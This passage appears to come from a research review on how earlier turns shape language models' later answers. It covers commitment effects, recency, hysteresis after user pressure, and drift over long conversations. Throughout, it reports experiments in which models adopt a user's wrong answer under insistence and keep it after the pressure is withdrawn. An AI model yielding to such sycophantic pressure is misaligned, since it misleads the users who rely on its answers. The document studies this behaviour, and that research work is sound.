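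Wang and Koch did not test a series of steps, and their data may not support this calculation. Their opposing arguments were always for positions at the middle or on the far side of the scale, so an argument could be close to the model's starting view only when that view was moderate. GPT-5.4 had just 13 cases at a distance of two points. A model that starts at one end of the scale might resist even a small step.

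### The effect on other questions

An earlier answer can also influence the answer to a different question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare dilemmas to 19 model configurations, asking either all the questions in one conversation or each in a new one. When the models had to choose between two patients, they left the choice to chance 83% of the time in the shared conversation and 64% in separate ones. On other questions, the differences had no consistent direction. This comparison can't separate the influence of earlier answers from that of earlier questions, because the new conversations contained neither.

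In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a model's earlier answer. Each conversation contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, followed by an answer that Armstrong inserted in the model's own turn. Armstrong then asked a second question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Two versions of the conversation differed only in a single token, the inserted answer, which was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other.

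The test covered 22 open-weight models with up to about 73 billion parameters. In 21 of them, changing the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it changed the probability by 71 points.

Armstrong then looked for the effect in the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives a question's *commitment direction*. The more similar two questions' directions were, the further answering "Yes" to the first, compared with "No", tended to shift the second answer towards "yes". The rank correlation between similarity and shift ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model.

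Averaging over many questions gave one shared direction for each layer. Armstrong removed it with this operation, in which h is the list of numbers for a token and u is the direction, scaled to length one:

new h = h − ((h · u) − m) u

The product h · u measures how far the token's state lies along the direction, and m is the average of this value in ordinary text. The operation sets this value to m for every token. For example, suppose the value is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the average is 1. Both values become 1, though the two states can still differ in other directions.

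After this change, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of it in the instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow users' requests). The earlier answer's influence therefore depends mostly on one direction, even though in larger models it reaches the second answer through many parts of the network.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in fewer than half of the question pairs. This can be reasonable, since a model that calls chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the meaning of the questions can't explain why the effect also varied with the system prompt. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first "Yes" made a second more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described an assistant.

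Removing the direction did little damage to most models, provided Armstrong left the first token of the text unchanged. In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a standard measure of error in predicting ordinary text rose by at most 1.3%. But the removal reversed Qwen3-1.7B's answers to 40% of questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-4B's answers to 34%. In those two models, the direction evidently also carries a general tendency to say yes or no.

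Armstrong varied the content of the earlier answer but not who gave it, so the direction may represent agreement or denial in general rather than the model's ownership of the answer. The questions also asked for short judgments, such as whether most politicians are honest, and the second question was always different from the first. Researchers have yet to test whether the same direction makes a model stick to its moral advice when a user challenges it.

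### Failing to turn a yes into a no

A model's commitment to its earlier answer does most harm when new information calls for a different one. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in *DERELAB* with a program that generates logic puzzles about invented objects and works out the correct answer after every message. For example, a model might be told that a "Kitylu" is red and that red objects are generally cubic, and conclude that the Kitylu is cubic. If the next message says that the Kitylu is an exception, the model should withdraw that conclusion.

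The table shows how often several models answered correctly after previously saying yes, on puzzles built from general rules like this one.

| Model | New information supports the yes | New information undermines the yes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% |
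| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% |

Extended reasoning almost closed the gap in Qwen3-32B. It isn't a reliable remedy, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still did badly.

After each answer, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the model whether the new information had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the weakening messages, far more than it acted on. For some models, the recognition rate depended on the order of the two questions. Gemma 4 31B recognised 97.0% of the weakening messages in the original order, but only 26.4% when the question about strengthening or weakening came first. In the original order, it had probably used the answer it had just given as a guide to the next one.

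The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 failed to withdraw a yes because it was committed to its earlier answers, since no condition hid those answers. The model may instead have misunderstood how exceptions work, in which case it would also say yes in a new conversation containing the same facts. The type of puzzle matters too, because GPT-5.1 was right 71.2% of the time when it had to withdraw a yes in puzzles about categories and their subcategories.

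A model could also be wrong by answering "unknown" instead of repeating its earlier yes. In the rule puzzles where the correct answer had changed, GPT-5-mini ended on its initial answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Many of GPT-5-mini's errors may therefore have come from switching to another wrong answer rather than keeping its initial one.

### Commitment against recency

Commitment and recency seem to conflict. A model that sticks to its first reply should end up closer to the first argument, but the models in Tennant and colleagues' moral conversations favoured the second argument.

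Commitment and recency effects can exist at once because researchers measure them with different comparisons. The commitment effect is the difference between seeing an earlier answer and not seeing it, while the recency effect is the difference between two orders of the arguments. In the belief-adjustment example, two opposing arguments each have a weight of 0.4, and the reasoner ends at 42 or 58 depending on their order. If the reasoner's first reply lowers the weight of the second argument to 0.35, the final positions become 45.5 and 54.5, so commitment reduces the recency effect without reversing it. The final position would favor the first argument only if the second weight fell below 2/7, a cut of about 29%.

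Kumaran and colleagues observed opposing effects of this kind in a single experiment. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence in that answer moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem. Even an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, got the model to change most answers it held with less than 77% confidence. With the first answer hidden, the model's final confidence in it was on average 30 percentage points too low. When the model could see the answer, its final confidence was about 9 points too high, because its commitment to the answer slightly more than offset its overreaction to the advice.

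The model overreacted to contradiction rather than to the advice's late position. All the advice came after the first answer, but the model gave agreeing advice only about 1.1 times the weight it deserved. Something similar may happen in moral conversations, where the second argument often contradicts the advice the model has just given. When both arguments arrive in one message, there is no earlier advice to contradict, and Tennant and colleagues found no average order effect. However, Gemma 3 12B overreacted even when it couldn't see the answer that the adviser was contradicting, which counts against this explanation.

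Which effect is stronger probably depends on how confident the model was in its first answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% could change most of the answers it had given with up to 96% confidence. If moral arguments work similarly, the later argument should have the advantage in a close dilemma, because the model has little confidence in its first reply. The form of the reply may also matter, since a letter or a number leaves less room for revision than the open-ended advice in Tennant and colleagues' conversations.

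The number of opponents also matters. In a third study, Wang and Koch had a model judge a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and judge it again. When all three opposed the model, the probability of its original answer fell below 50% in 41.5% of cases for the five more capable models and in 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. When one of the three took its side, this happened in 7.3% and 69.1% of cases. The more capable models could evidently keep an answer despite two later objections, but their original answer was always visible, so commitment may not be the reason.

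A direct test could send a model two opposing moral arguments in separate messages, in both orders, and use Li and colleagues' method of replacing earlier replies. The model would see its real reply, a neutral acknowledgement, or the same reply credited to another adviser. If commitment to the earlier reply reduces the recency effect, the later argument should have more influence when the real reply is hidden, as the opposing advice did for Gemma 3 12B. If the later argument has more influence because it contradicts a visible recommendation, or because the reply has already dismissed the first argument, hiding the reply should weaken the recency effect.

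## Whether a position returns after pressure is withdrawn

Researchers can check for hysteresis with a loop test. They push a model towards one answer, withdraw the pressure, ask again, and compare the model's position with the one it takes in a clean context.

### The hysteresis gap

Shnaidman measures the remaining difference by the probability of w, the answer that the user pushed:

hysteresis gap = p(w after withdrawal) − p(w in the clean context)

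The clean probability must be subtracted because models lean toward some wrong answers before anyone argues for them. On a benchmark of difficult academic questions, for example, Mistral-7B assigned an average probability of 0.091 in the clean context to the wrong answer that the user would later push. After the user's strongest push, this rose to 0.915. When the user then asked the model to ignore the earlier preference, it fell only to 0.750. The gap is 0.750 − 0.091 = 0.659, so about 80% of the rise remained after the request.

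A gap of zero means that the pushed answer is as probable as it was in the clean context, without any pressure, and a negative gap means that it is less probable.

### Three pushes and a reset

Shnaidman tested seven small open-weight models on 500 questions from each of two factual benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions from many academic subjects. For each question, Shnaidman chose one wrong option at random, and the user pushed that option with every model.

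The user applied pressure in three messages, first saying they thought the wrong answer might be right, then that they were "pretty sure", and finally that it was definitely correct. Each message repeated the question, and the model answered with a letter. The user then suggested that the model might ignore the earlier preference and, after another answer, asked more firmly. The table shows the hysteresis gap after that last request, which Shnaidman calls an ordinary reset.

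| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

The average gap is 0.303, but the models differ widely. The two smallest models kept most of the pushed answer's gain on both benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, four of the larger models returned close to their clean position, and Llama-3.1-8B slightly overshot it. On MMLU-Pro, a sizeable shift remained in every model, and Qwen2.5-14B did no better than Qwen2.5-7B.

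The models may have had less knowledge to return to on MMLU-Pro, where none answered more than 46% of the questions correctly in a fresh conversation. But lack of knowledge cannot explain all the errors that remained after the reset. Of the MMLU-Pro questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly in a fresh conversation, it got 80% wrong after the pressure and the reset. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the figure was still 40% on TruthfulQA, where the model knew more.

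### Nine ways to take the pressure back

The ordinary reset is one of nine recovery operations in the study. For eight of them, Shnaidman counted how many of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark returned to clean behaviour.

| Operation | What happens to the earlier conversation | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset: the user asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | Stays in the context | 2 of 14 |
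| Retraction: the user admits that the earlier claim was wrong | Stays in the context | 2 of 14 |
| System reset: the developer's instructions warn against unsupported user claims | Stays in the context | 2 of 14 |
| Self-verification: the user asks the model to check its answer internally | Stays in the context | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A summary without the pushed answer replaces it | 11 of 14 |
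| Factual reconstruction | The question, the options and a note excluding user claims replace it | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion | Disappears completely | 14 of 14 |
| Truncation | Disappears, except for the request to ignore it | 14 of 14 |
| Trusted evidence | Stays in the context, with evidence for the right answer added | Not counted |

Removing the pressure usually restored clean behaviour, but talking about it rarely did. The counts somewhat exaggerate this difference because the standard for restoration is strict. A pair counts as restored only if its average hysteresis gap is within 0.025 of zero and four other averages, including accuracy, stay close to their clean values. After an ordinary reset, Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA had a gap of only 0.011 but still failed, because its accuracy was 66.6% instead of 70.0% and the standard allows a loss of only one point. Retraction met the standard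 in 2 of 14 pairs, but it may have had some effect in the other twelve.

We learn little from the perfect score for deletion because the prompt after deletion is identical to the clean prompt. Truncation is more informative because it shows that a request to ignore an earlier preference does no harm when the context contains no such preference.

Shnaidman measured each model's position from its next-token probabilities, so the models had no room to write out a check. The low score for self-verification therefore reflects only the effect of telling a model to verify, and a model that reasoned at length before answering might do better.

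Accuracy was 0.368 after an ordinary reset and 0.929 with trusted evidence, and the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmark's reference answers, and with it the models scored well above their clean performance, averaging 90.3% on MMLU-Pro. This shows that strong evidence can outweigh old pressure that is still in the context, which is different from a return to the original position. Such evidence can't be built for a moral dilemma, because a moral dilemma has no reference answer.

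### What the residue consists of

In a control experiment, a neutral conversation of the same length produced a gap of −0.007, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The effect also doesn't depend on the wrong answer being tempting. In the third of cases where the pushed answer was least plausible, its average probability still rose from 0.0001 in the clean context to 0.230 after the reset.

Shnaidman also had the user push the correct answer, which still had an average probability of 0.755 after the reset. Confident repetition therefore does not always pull a model towards error. The result is also consistent with a pushed answer tending to persist whether it is right or wrong.

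In another control, the earlier conversation mentioned the wrong answer without pressing for it. Remarking that "some people mention" the answer left a gap of 0.165, more than half of the 0.303 that followed real pressure. Even stating that the answer was unsupported or incorrect left a gap of 0.072. It seems that mentioning an answer can make it more probable, even when the mention rejects it. Pressure widens the gap further, but the controls don't separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of repetition, because the pressure conversations also repeated the answer more often.

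To test whether models were just repeating a letter, Shnaidman shuffled the option labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B after the reset. The model chose the pushed answer's old letter about as often as chance would predict. It chose the text of that answer, under its new letter, in 55% of cases on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro, so the remaining effect follows the content of the answer.

A truncation test on five pairs with large gaps shows how the residue depends on each push. The average gap was 0.462 with all three pushes in the context, 0.408 without the strongest, 0.278 without the two strongest, and 0.001 with none. The decline is gradual, although Shnaidman describes it as a boundary between contaminated and clean contexts. The last step is large because the mildest push, a single message suggesting that the answer "might be" the wrong one, left 60% of the full residue on its own.

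Each push also added a reply from the model to the conversation. By the time of the reset, the conversation with a model that had given in contained several of its own wrong answers, so the commitment effect could account for part of the gap. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the user's pressure. Replacing the model's replies with neutral acknowledgements, as Li and colleagues did in finished conversations, would help to separate them.

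### Recovery in newer models

The seven models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and were already old in late 2026. They answered factual questions with a single letter, without reasoning. Recent studies of larger models applied pressure until the conversation ended, so they can show only whether a model recovers under continued pressure.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with reasoning switched off. The user asked a question and then pushed the same answer in each of the next three messages. In 84% of the conversations where the model had adopted the pushed answer by the end, it switched immediately after the first push. This fits Shnaidman's finding that one mild suggestion produces much of the effect.

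Models sometimes abandoned a concession later in the conversation. Yang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user's mood changed and the model gave in to the first or second push. By the final reply, GPT-5.6 Luna no longer endorsed the pushed answer in 56.5% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 55.9% and Grok 4.3 in 48.3%. These reversals may be reactions to the change of mood rather than returns to the original view. For example, when the user went from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of the user's personal choices fell from 85% to 30%. A person might also hesitate to encourage a decision by someone who is now in despair.

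Yang and colleagues reran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. Neither adopted a pushed answer to any of the logic and algebra problems, so there was no changed answer that could revert once the pressure stopped. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5 still came to endorse the pushed choice in 25% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. Questions without a checkable answer are therefore more useful for looking for hysteresis in these models.

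How long a change lasts may also depend on the kind of pressure. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, with ten rounds of pressure after it had made a correct medical decision. Simple disagreement caused the most changes, in 22.7% of cases, but they were usually brief. Naming a particular wrong answer caused fewer changes, but they lasted longer. This might be because disagreement alone gives a model a reason to doubt its answer but no alternative to adopt.

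Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used a model to play a stubborn user who adapted each challenge to the tested model's last reply. Models that resisted better were also more likely to recover after a partial concession. When a model conceded fully and its reasoning was readable, the reasoning still contained the correct position in most cases. Such a model might return to that position quickly if the user withdrew the claim, but the study could not test this because each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in completely.

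### Correcting a misunderstanding

A user's opening message can also mislead a model by accident, when it is ambiguous and the model guesses the wrong meaning. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes a polished, optimistic memo. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes but still plays down the failure.

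Lin and colleagues at Meta tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks of this kind, giving them the same information in different arrangements. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Success was higher when all the information was given at once, at 54.2% for Pro and 62.3% for Flash.

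The researchers attribute the difference to early commitment, in which a model settles on one reading and then patches its work instead of starting again. They also scored how much of the abandoned reading survived in the final output. When the ambiguous request came first, the average score was about twice as high for coding (0.256) as for writing (0.125). This makes sense if a wrong assumption shapes a program's whole structure, whereas a writer can change a memo's tone paragraph by paragraph.

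They caution that the comparison of orders may partly reflect recency, and that the leftover traces did not increase consistently with the ambiguous order in both models. A plain recency effect should have helped when the clarification came late, because the model would have given it more weight. But changing the order also changes which other instructions are near the end, and the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of their position. In addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the outputs, including its own.

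In a further test, the user followed the clarification by telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old reading disappeared. This seems to conflict with Shnaidman's results, where requests to ignore earlier messages rarely worked. However, the models here were larger, and they were told to redo a piece of work, which is more specific than disregarding an opinion. The test was also small, since the study's intervention experiments had about 200 trials in total.

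Summaries had different effects in the two studies. Shnaidman's neutral summary, a fixed text that never named the pushed answer, restored clean behaviour in most pairs. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, replacing the full history with a summary increased the traces of the abandoned reading from 0.177 to 0.228. Of the summaries they examined, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. Shortening the history through context editing is evidently a practical remedy only if the summary leaves out the mistaken assumption.

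### When the original answer should not return

The loop test assumes that the model should return to the answer it gives in a clean context. That is reasonable when the only support for the changed answer was a user's bare assertion. It is less clearly reasonable when the user also gave a good reason, because withdrawing one piece of support may leave the other in place.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) shows how models can go wrong when a user withdraws a statement. In one task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The model is told that candidate B has priority, so it picks B. The user then withdraws that statement. The answer should now change unless B also has the highest score.

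Ten open-weight models all chose the correct answer at the start. After one reason for that answer was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Many seem to have treated the loss of one reason for an answer as a reason against it. Writing a brief explanation before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same. Results varied widely among the five models compared, with Qwen3-14B keeping the correct answer 17% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91%.

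Shnaidman's models tended to keep an answer that no longer had support, while Park and colleagues' models tended to drop one that still had some. The findings are compatible because in both experiments the retraction is one more message for the model to interpret, and the earlier text remains. The retraction can therefore have too little effect or too much.

This complicates the loop test for moral questions. Suppose a user insists on buying from the dollar store and mentions that 200 children will attend the event. If the user later drops the demand, the comparison conversation still has to include the number of children, because it remains relevant, unless the user says the number was a mistake. If someone answers an argument without withdrawing it, the comparison should include both the argument and the answer. Otherwise, the researcher may mistake a reasonable response to an extra consideration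 for a lasting effect of pressure.

### A two-sided test for values

A stricter test keeps the arguments the same and approaches the final question from opposite directions. The researcher takes a close dilemma with, for example, two arguments for buying and two of similar strength against. In one conversation, the user presses the arguments for buying until the model strongly supports it, then presents the arguments against to bring it back towards balance. The other conversation contains the same messages with the two sides reversed, so the model approaches balance from strong opposition. The result is the difference between the two final positions:

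loop width = final position after starting from support − final position after starting from opposition

The width is zero if the model's position depends only on the arguments. It is positive if each early push has a lasting effect, because the conversation that began with support then ends closer to buying. The measure doesn't require a correct answer, so it can be used for questions about values.

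Pushing the model in both directions also helps separate the lasting effect of a push from the general effect of a long conversation. Suppose that support for buying is 50 out of 100 in the clean context, and that any long conversation makes the model more cautious and lowers support to 45. A researcher who pushed the model only towards opposition would find it 5 points below its clean position and might conclude that the push had a lasting effect. With one conversation in each direction, both would end at 45 and the width would be zero.

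Recency is a more serious difficulty, because each conversation ends with arguments from the side that didn't open it. In the belief-adjustment model with a constant weight of 0.4, a reasoner who starts at 50 and hears two arguments for buying moves up to 82. Two arguments against then bring the reasoner down to about 29.5. In the reverse order, the reasoner ends at about 70.5. The loop width, which is the first result minus the second, is about −41, and a recency effect this large could hide a real lasting effect of the early arguments.

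One solution is to end both conversations with the same message, restating all four arguments in a fixed order and asking for a verdict. The clean context would contain only that message. A positive width would then be good evidence of hysteresis, because the most recent text is identical. A negative width would mean the side presented second still had an advantage. The restatement might remove the effect, so the researcher should also record the positions before it.

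The researcher would also have to confirm that the model reached both strong support and strong opposition, by asking it for a rating in copies of the conversation. Repeated runs would show how much the width varies by chance. Replacing the model's replies with acknowledgements would show whether commitment to its earlier advice holds it back.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on value positions. Wang and Koch come closest. They planted a moral position and then argued for the model's original one, but they approached each original position from only one side. Tennant and colleagues reversed moral arguments in full conversations, but they used a single argument on each side and did not first try to drive the model to an extreme.

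The factual results can't substitute for the missing experiment on moral positions. Wang and Koch found that on moral dilemmas, the distance between a proposed view and a model's own affected how far the model moved. When they repeated the test on 17 factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance, though with so few questions the test could have missed a weak effect. Moral positions might show more hysteresis than factual ones, because a model close to indifference has no firm answer to return to. They might also show less, if the model reconsiders the arguments each time and gives little weight to its earlier position.

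## Whether long conversations erase or keep the effect of their route

In a loop test, the user retracts an earlier attempt to persuade the model. Most conversations continue without a retraction, but later turns may still shrink an early difference between them. Suppose two users ask about the dollar store, and the model's first reply favours buying in one conversation and opposes it in the other. Twenty turns later, the model may be equally likely to recommend buying in both, or its position in each may still be close to its first reply.

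### Forgetting and persistence in a two-state model

A *Markov chain* can describe both outcomes. It moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here the states are the model's two possible recommendations, "buy" and "don't buy". Let p be the probability that the model switches from "buy" to "don't buy" in one turn, and q the probability that it switches the other way.

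If p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, a conversation that starts at "buy" has an 80% chance of being there after one turn, 70% after two and 65% after three. For a conversation that starts at "don't buy", the chances of being at "buy" are 30%, 45% and 52.5%. Both approach 60%, which is q/(p + q), and the gap between them halves with each turn. In general:

gap after t turns = (1 − p − q)^t

The *mixing time* is the number of turns it takes for the probabilities to come within a chosen tolerance of their long-run values, whatever the starting state. The table uses a tolerance of five percentage points.

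| Switching probabilities | Gap after 1 turn | Gap after 5 turns | Gap after 10 turns | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | 50 points | 3 points | 0.1 points | 4 turns |
| p = 0.02, q = 0.03 | 95 points | 77 points | 60 points | 49 turns |

Both chains recommend buying 60% of the time in the long run. When switching is rare, though, few conversations last long enough for the starting point to stop mattering.

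Even after a chain loses the effect of its starting point, conversations can still end at different answers. In the first row, 40% of very long conversations end at "don't buy", whichever way they began. Losing the effect of the opening helps if the conversation began with a user's insistence or a chance first reply. But if it began with a good argument, that argument should still count at the end, and a model that has lost its effect will show recency.

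The Markov chain assumes that only the latest verdict matters, but a language model processes the whole conversation at each turn. The chain can still predict average accuracy well. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), a fitted chain predicted accuracy on maths questions at the tenth turn to within 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accurate averages do not show that the chain captures how each conversation depends on its history.

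### Positions tend to move early

In Geng and colleagues' debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated verdict in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. These figures pool moral dilemmas with safety questions, so they don't measure changes in values alone. Geng and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's resistance in the one-sided persuasion tests to its frequent refusals on the safety questions. Its average may therefore understate how easily it can be persuaded on the moral dilemmas.

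To see when persuasion changed the models, researchers stopped one-sided persuasion of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 after different numbers of rounds, from two to ten. The models' stated verdicts changed early and then levelled off, but their choices of action, such as which tool to use, kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A test that ended once the stated verdicts settled would miss this later change in behaviour.

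In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with factual and safety questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven small open-weight models, all now old. When a model first answered correctly, it then received three messages in a row arguing for a wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation history. The first message usually had the largest effect. After all three, GPT-4o had abandoned 51% of its correct answers on factual questions and 12% on safety questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 97% and 94%.

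Changing an answer early was sometimes an improvement. When GPT-4o's first answer to a factual question was wrong and the messages argued for the right one, it accepted the correction 85% of the time. The quality of the argument mattered less than one might expect. Messages that cited evidence for the wrong answer changed 41% of the two GPT models' correct answers, and messages that simply repeated the wrong answer changed 32%.

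These results could occur even if the first message is no more persuasive than later ones. Suppose that every message persuades the model in 40% of the conversations where it has not yet switched. The first message then produces switches in 40% of all conversations, the second in 24% and the third in about 14%. To find out whether later messages are weaker, researchers need the switching rate for each message among conversations where the model has not yet switched. Even that rate may fall because the answers that are easiest to change switch first, leaving the more resistant ones.

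When a model shifts its position also depends on how the user talks. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations about matters of opinion across ten models. The model gave the same verdict at the first and last turns in only 31.5% of them. Models tended to concede at once when the user argued a case, which left little room to shift further. When the user asked directly for their opinion, they resisted at first and gave way gradually.

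Reading can change a model's answers more slowly than persuasion does. Geng and colleagues had models read political books and then answer survey questions. With two conservative works, the shift kept growing as the text lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive works, it usually appeared early or not at all. Grok 4 changed the most, altering 27.2% of its answers on average after in-depth reading. It still shifted when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to the survey topics, which suggests that a text's general slant can matter as well as its specific arguments. The test was small, with six texts and ten topics.

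The conservative text was only in Grok 4's context, although Geng describes the model as having been "trained" on it in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after the reading or persuasion, so their results do not show whether the shifts would fade if the conversation moved on.

### When the starting point fades

In Bandaru and colleagues' political debates, the early effect of speaking order had largely disappeared by the closing statements, which is evidence that long conversations can erase the effect of their route on questions of value and policy. The request for a closing statement seems itself to have moved the debaters. Bandaru and colleagues measured how far each debater's last attitude moved from its average in the middle rounds back towards its opening attitude, with 1 meaning a full return and 0 meaning no movement. The neutral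 debater scored 0.43 when the prompt announced the end of the debate and 0.31 when the last round was an ordinary one.

The Republican debater scored −2.18 with the announcement and −0.03 without it, so its closing statement took it further from where it had started, towards the Democrat on most topics. The exact size of this score means little, because the ratio becomes very large when a debater has hardly moved during the middle rounds. But the direction suggests that the shared endpoint reflects the leanings of the underlying model, Llama 3.2, at least as much as the exchange of arguments. If a model has a strong default position, it can return to that position whatever the speaking order, without weighing the arguments.

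A more direct test is to start groups on opposite sides. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six simulated citizens, all played by the same model, debate a policy question for three rounds. All six started on position A in some groups and on position B in others. On education and care, the GPT-6 Luna groups that started entirely on B ended entirely on A. On housing, the GPT-4.1 mini groups that started entirely on B ended with an average of 4.3 members on A, compared with 3.8 in groups that started entirely on A. But on climate technology, the GPT-6 Sol groups ended on the side they started on.

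The same conversation format can therefore erase the effect of the starting side on one question and preserve it on another. When the effect persists, the citizens' descriptions may be part of the reason, since they differ between groups and remain in the context. But the descriptions cannot explain why an entire group changed sides, which suggests that the model tends toward its default position.

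The effect of instructing a model to favour a value can also wear off. *Model vs. User* (2026) compared four ways of steering a model towards a value. In one condition, all four moved the model towards power for the first three or four turns. By the seventh turn, the model steered by one method had returned to favouring universalism, as it did without steering, while under another method it kept favouring power throughout. An average over the whole conversation would hide this difference.

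Agreement between speakers does not show that a conversation has lost the effect of its starting point. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) had pairs of models with assigned personas discuss matters of opinion. Between 42% and 70% of conversations began in disagreement, depending on the model and dataset, and most ended in agreement, though Gemma was an exception. But one pair may agree to support a proposal and another to oppose it, so the starting point can still affect which position they agree on.

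### Context equilibria

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's drift approaches a stable level, which they call a context equilibrium, instead of growing without limit. Their results concern style rules and task goals, not values. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points while the user made increasingly incompatible requests, such as adding a personal anecdote.

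At each of eight turns, the researchers measured the difference between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. If D is this difference, they fitted the line:

change in D by the next turn = a + bD

The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of about 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the model back after a large deviation.

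Random variation around a fixed level is a simpler explanation for the slope. It involves no force, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by an ordinary one. Adding D to both sides gives a next value of a + (1 + b)D, so 1 + b is the fraction of the present deviation that carries over, like 1 − p − q in the Markov chain. This fraction was 0.04 for GPT-4.1 and −0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, so almost nothing carried over, as random variation would produce.

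Eight turns also give only seven turn-to-turn changes to fit. When the researchers added reminders of the original rules, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope would make deviations switch direction and grow by 44% each turn, whereas near a stable equilibrium they would shrink. The experiment is better evidence that drift stayed bounded over a short conversation than that a particular mechanism kept it bounded.

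Reminders reduced the average divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6 to 12% in a second set of conversations, where models played customers with goals such as booking a flight. However, a stable distance from GPT-4.1 does not show whether the effect of a route lasts, because responses in two conversations can be equally far from GPT-4.1's and support opposite conclusions. Dongre and colleagues also did not compare different routes to the same final question.

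### Habits that carry over

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, used a two-state Markov chain to measure whether a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. Two sets of trivia questions tested for wrong answers, and two other sets tested for sycophancy on factual questions. A model counts as sycophantic in one of these if it agrees with a user who confidently gives a wrong answer, and in the other if it fails to confirm the right answer of a user who expresses strong self-doubt.

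They added the probability of staying in one state to the probability of staying in the other, which gives the trace of the matrix of switching probabilities. This sum is 1 when the previous reply has no influence. The amount above 1 is the fraction of a difference between two conversations that remains after one turn. For example, a value of 0.33 means that a sycophantic reply is 33 percentage points more likely after another sycophantic reply than after a non-sycophantic one. The table gives this fraction.

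| | Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Sycophancy, user right but unsure | Sycophancy, user wrong but confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three open-weight models | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.01 |

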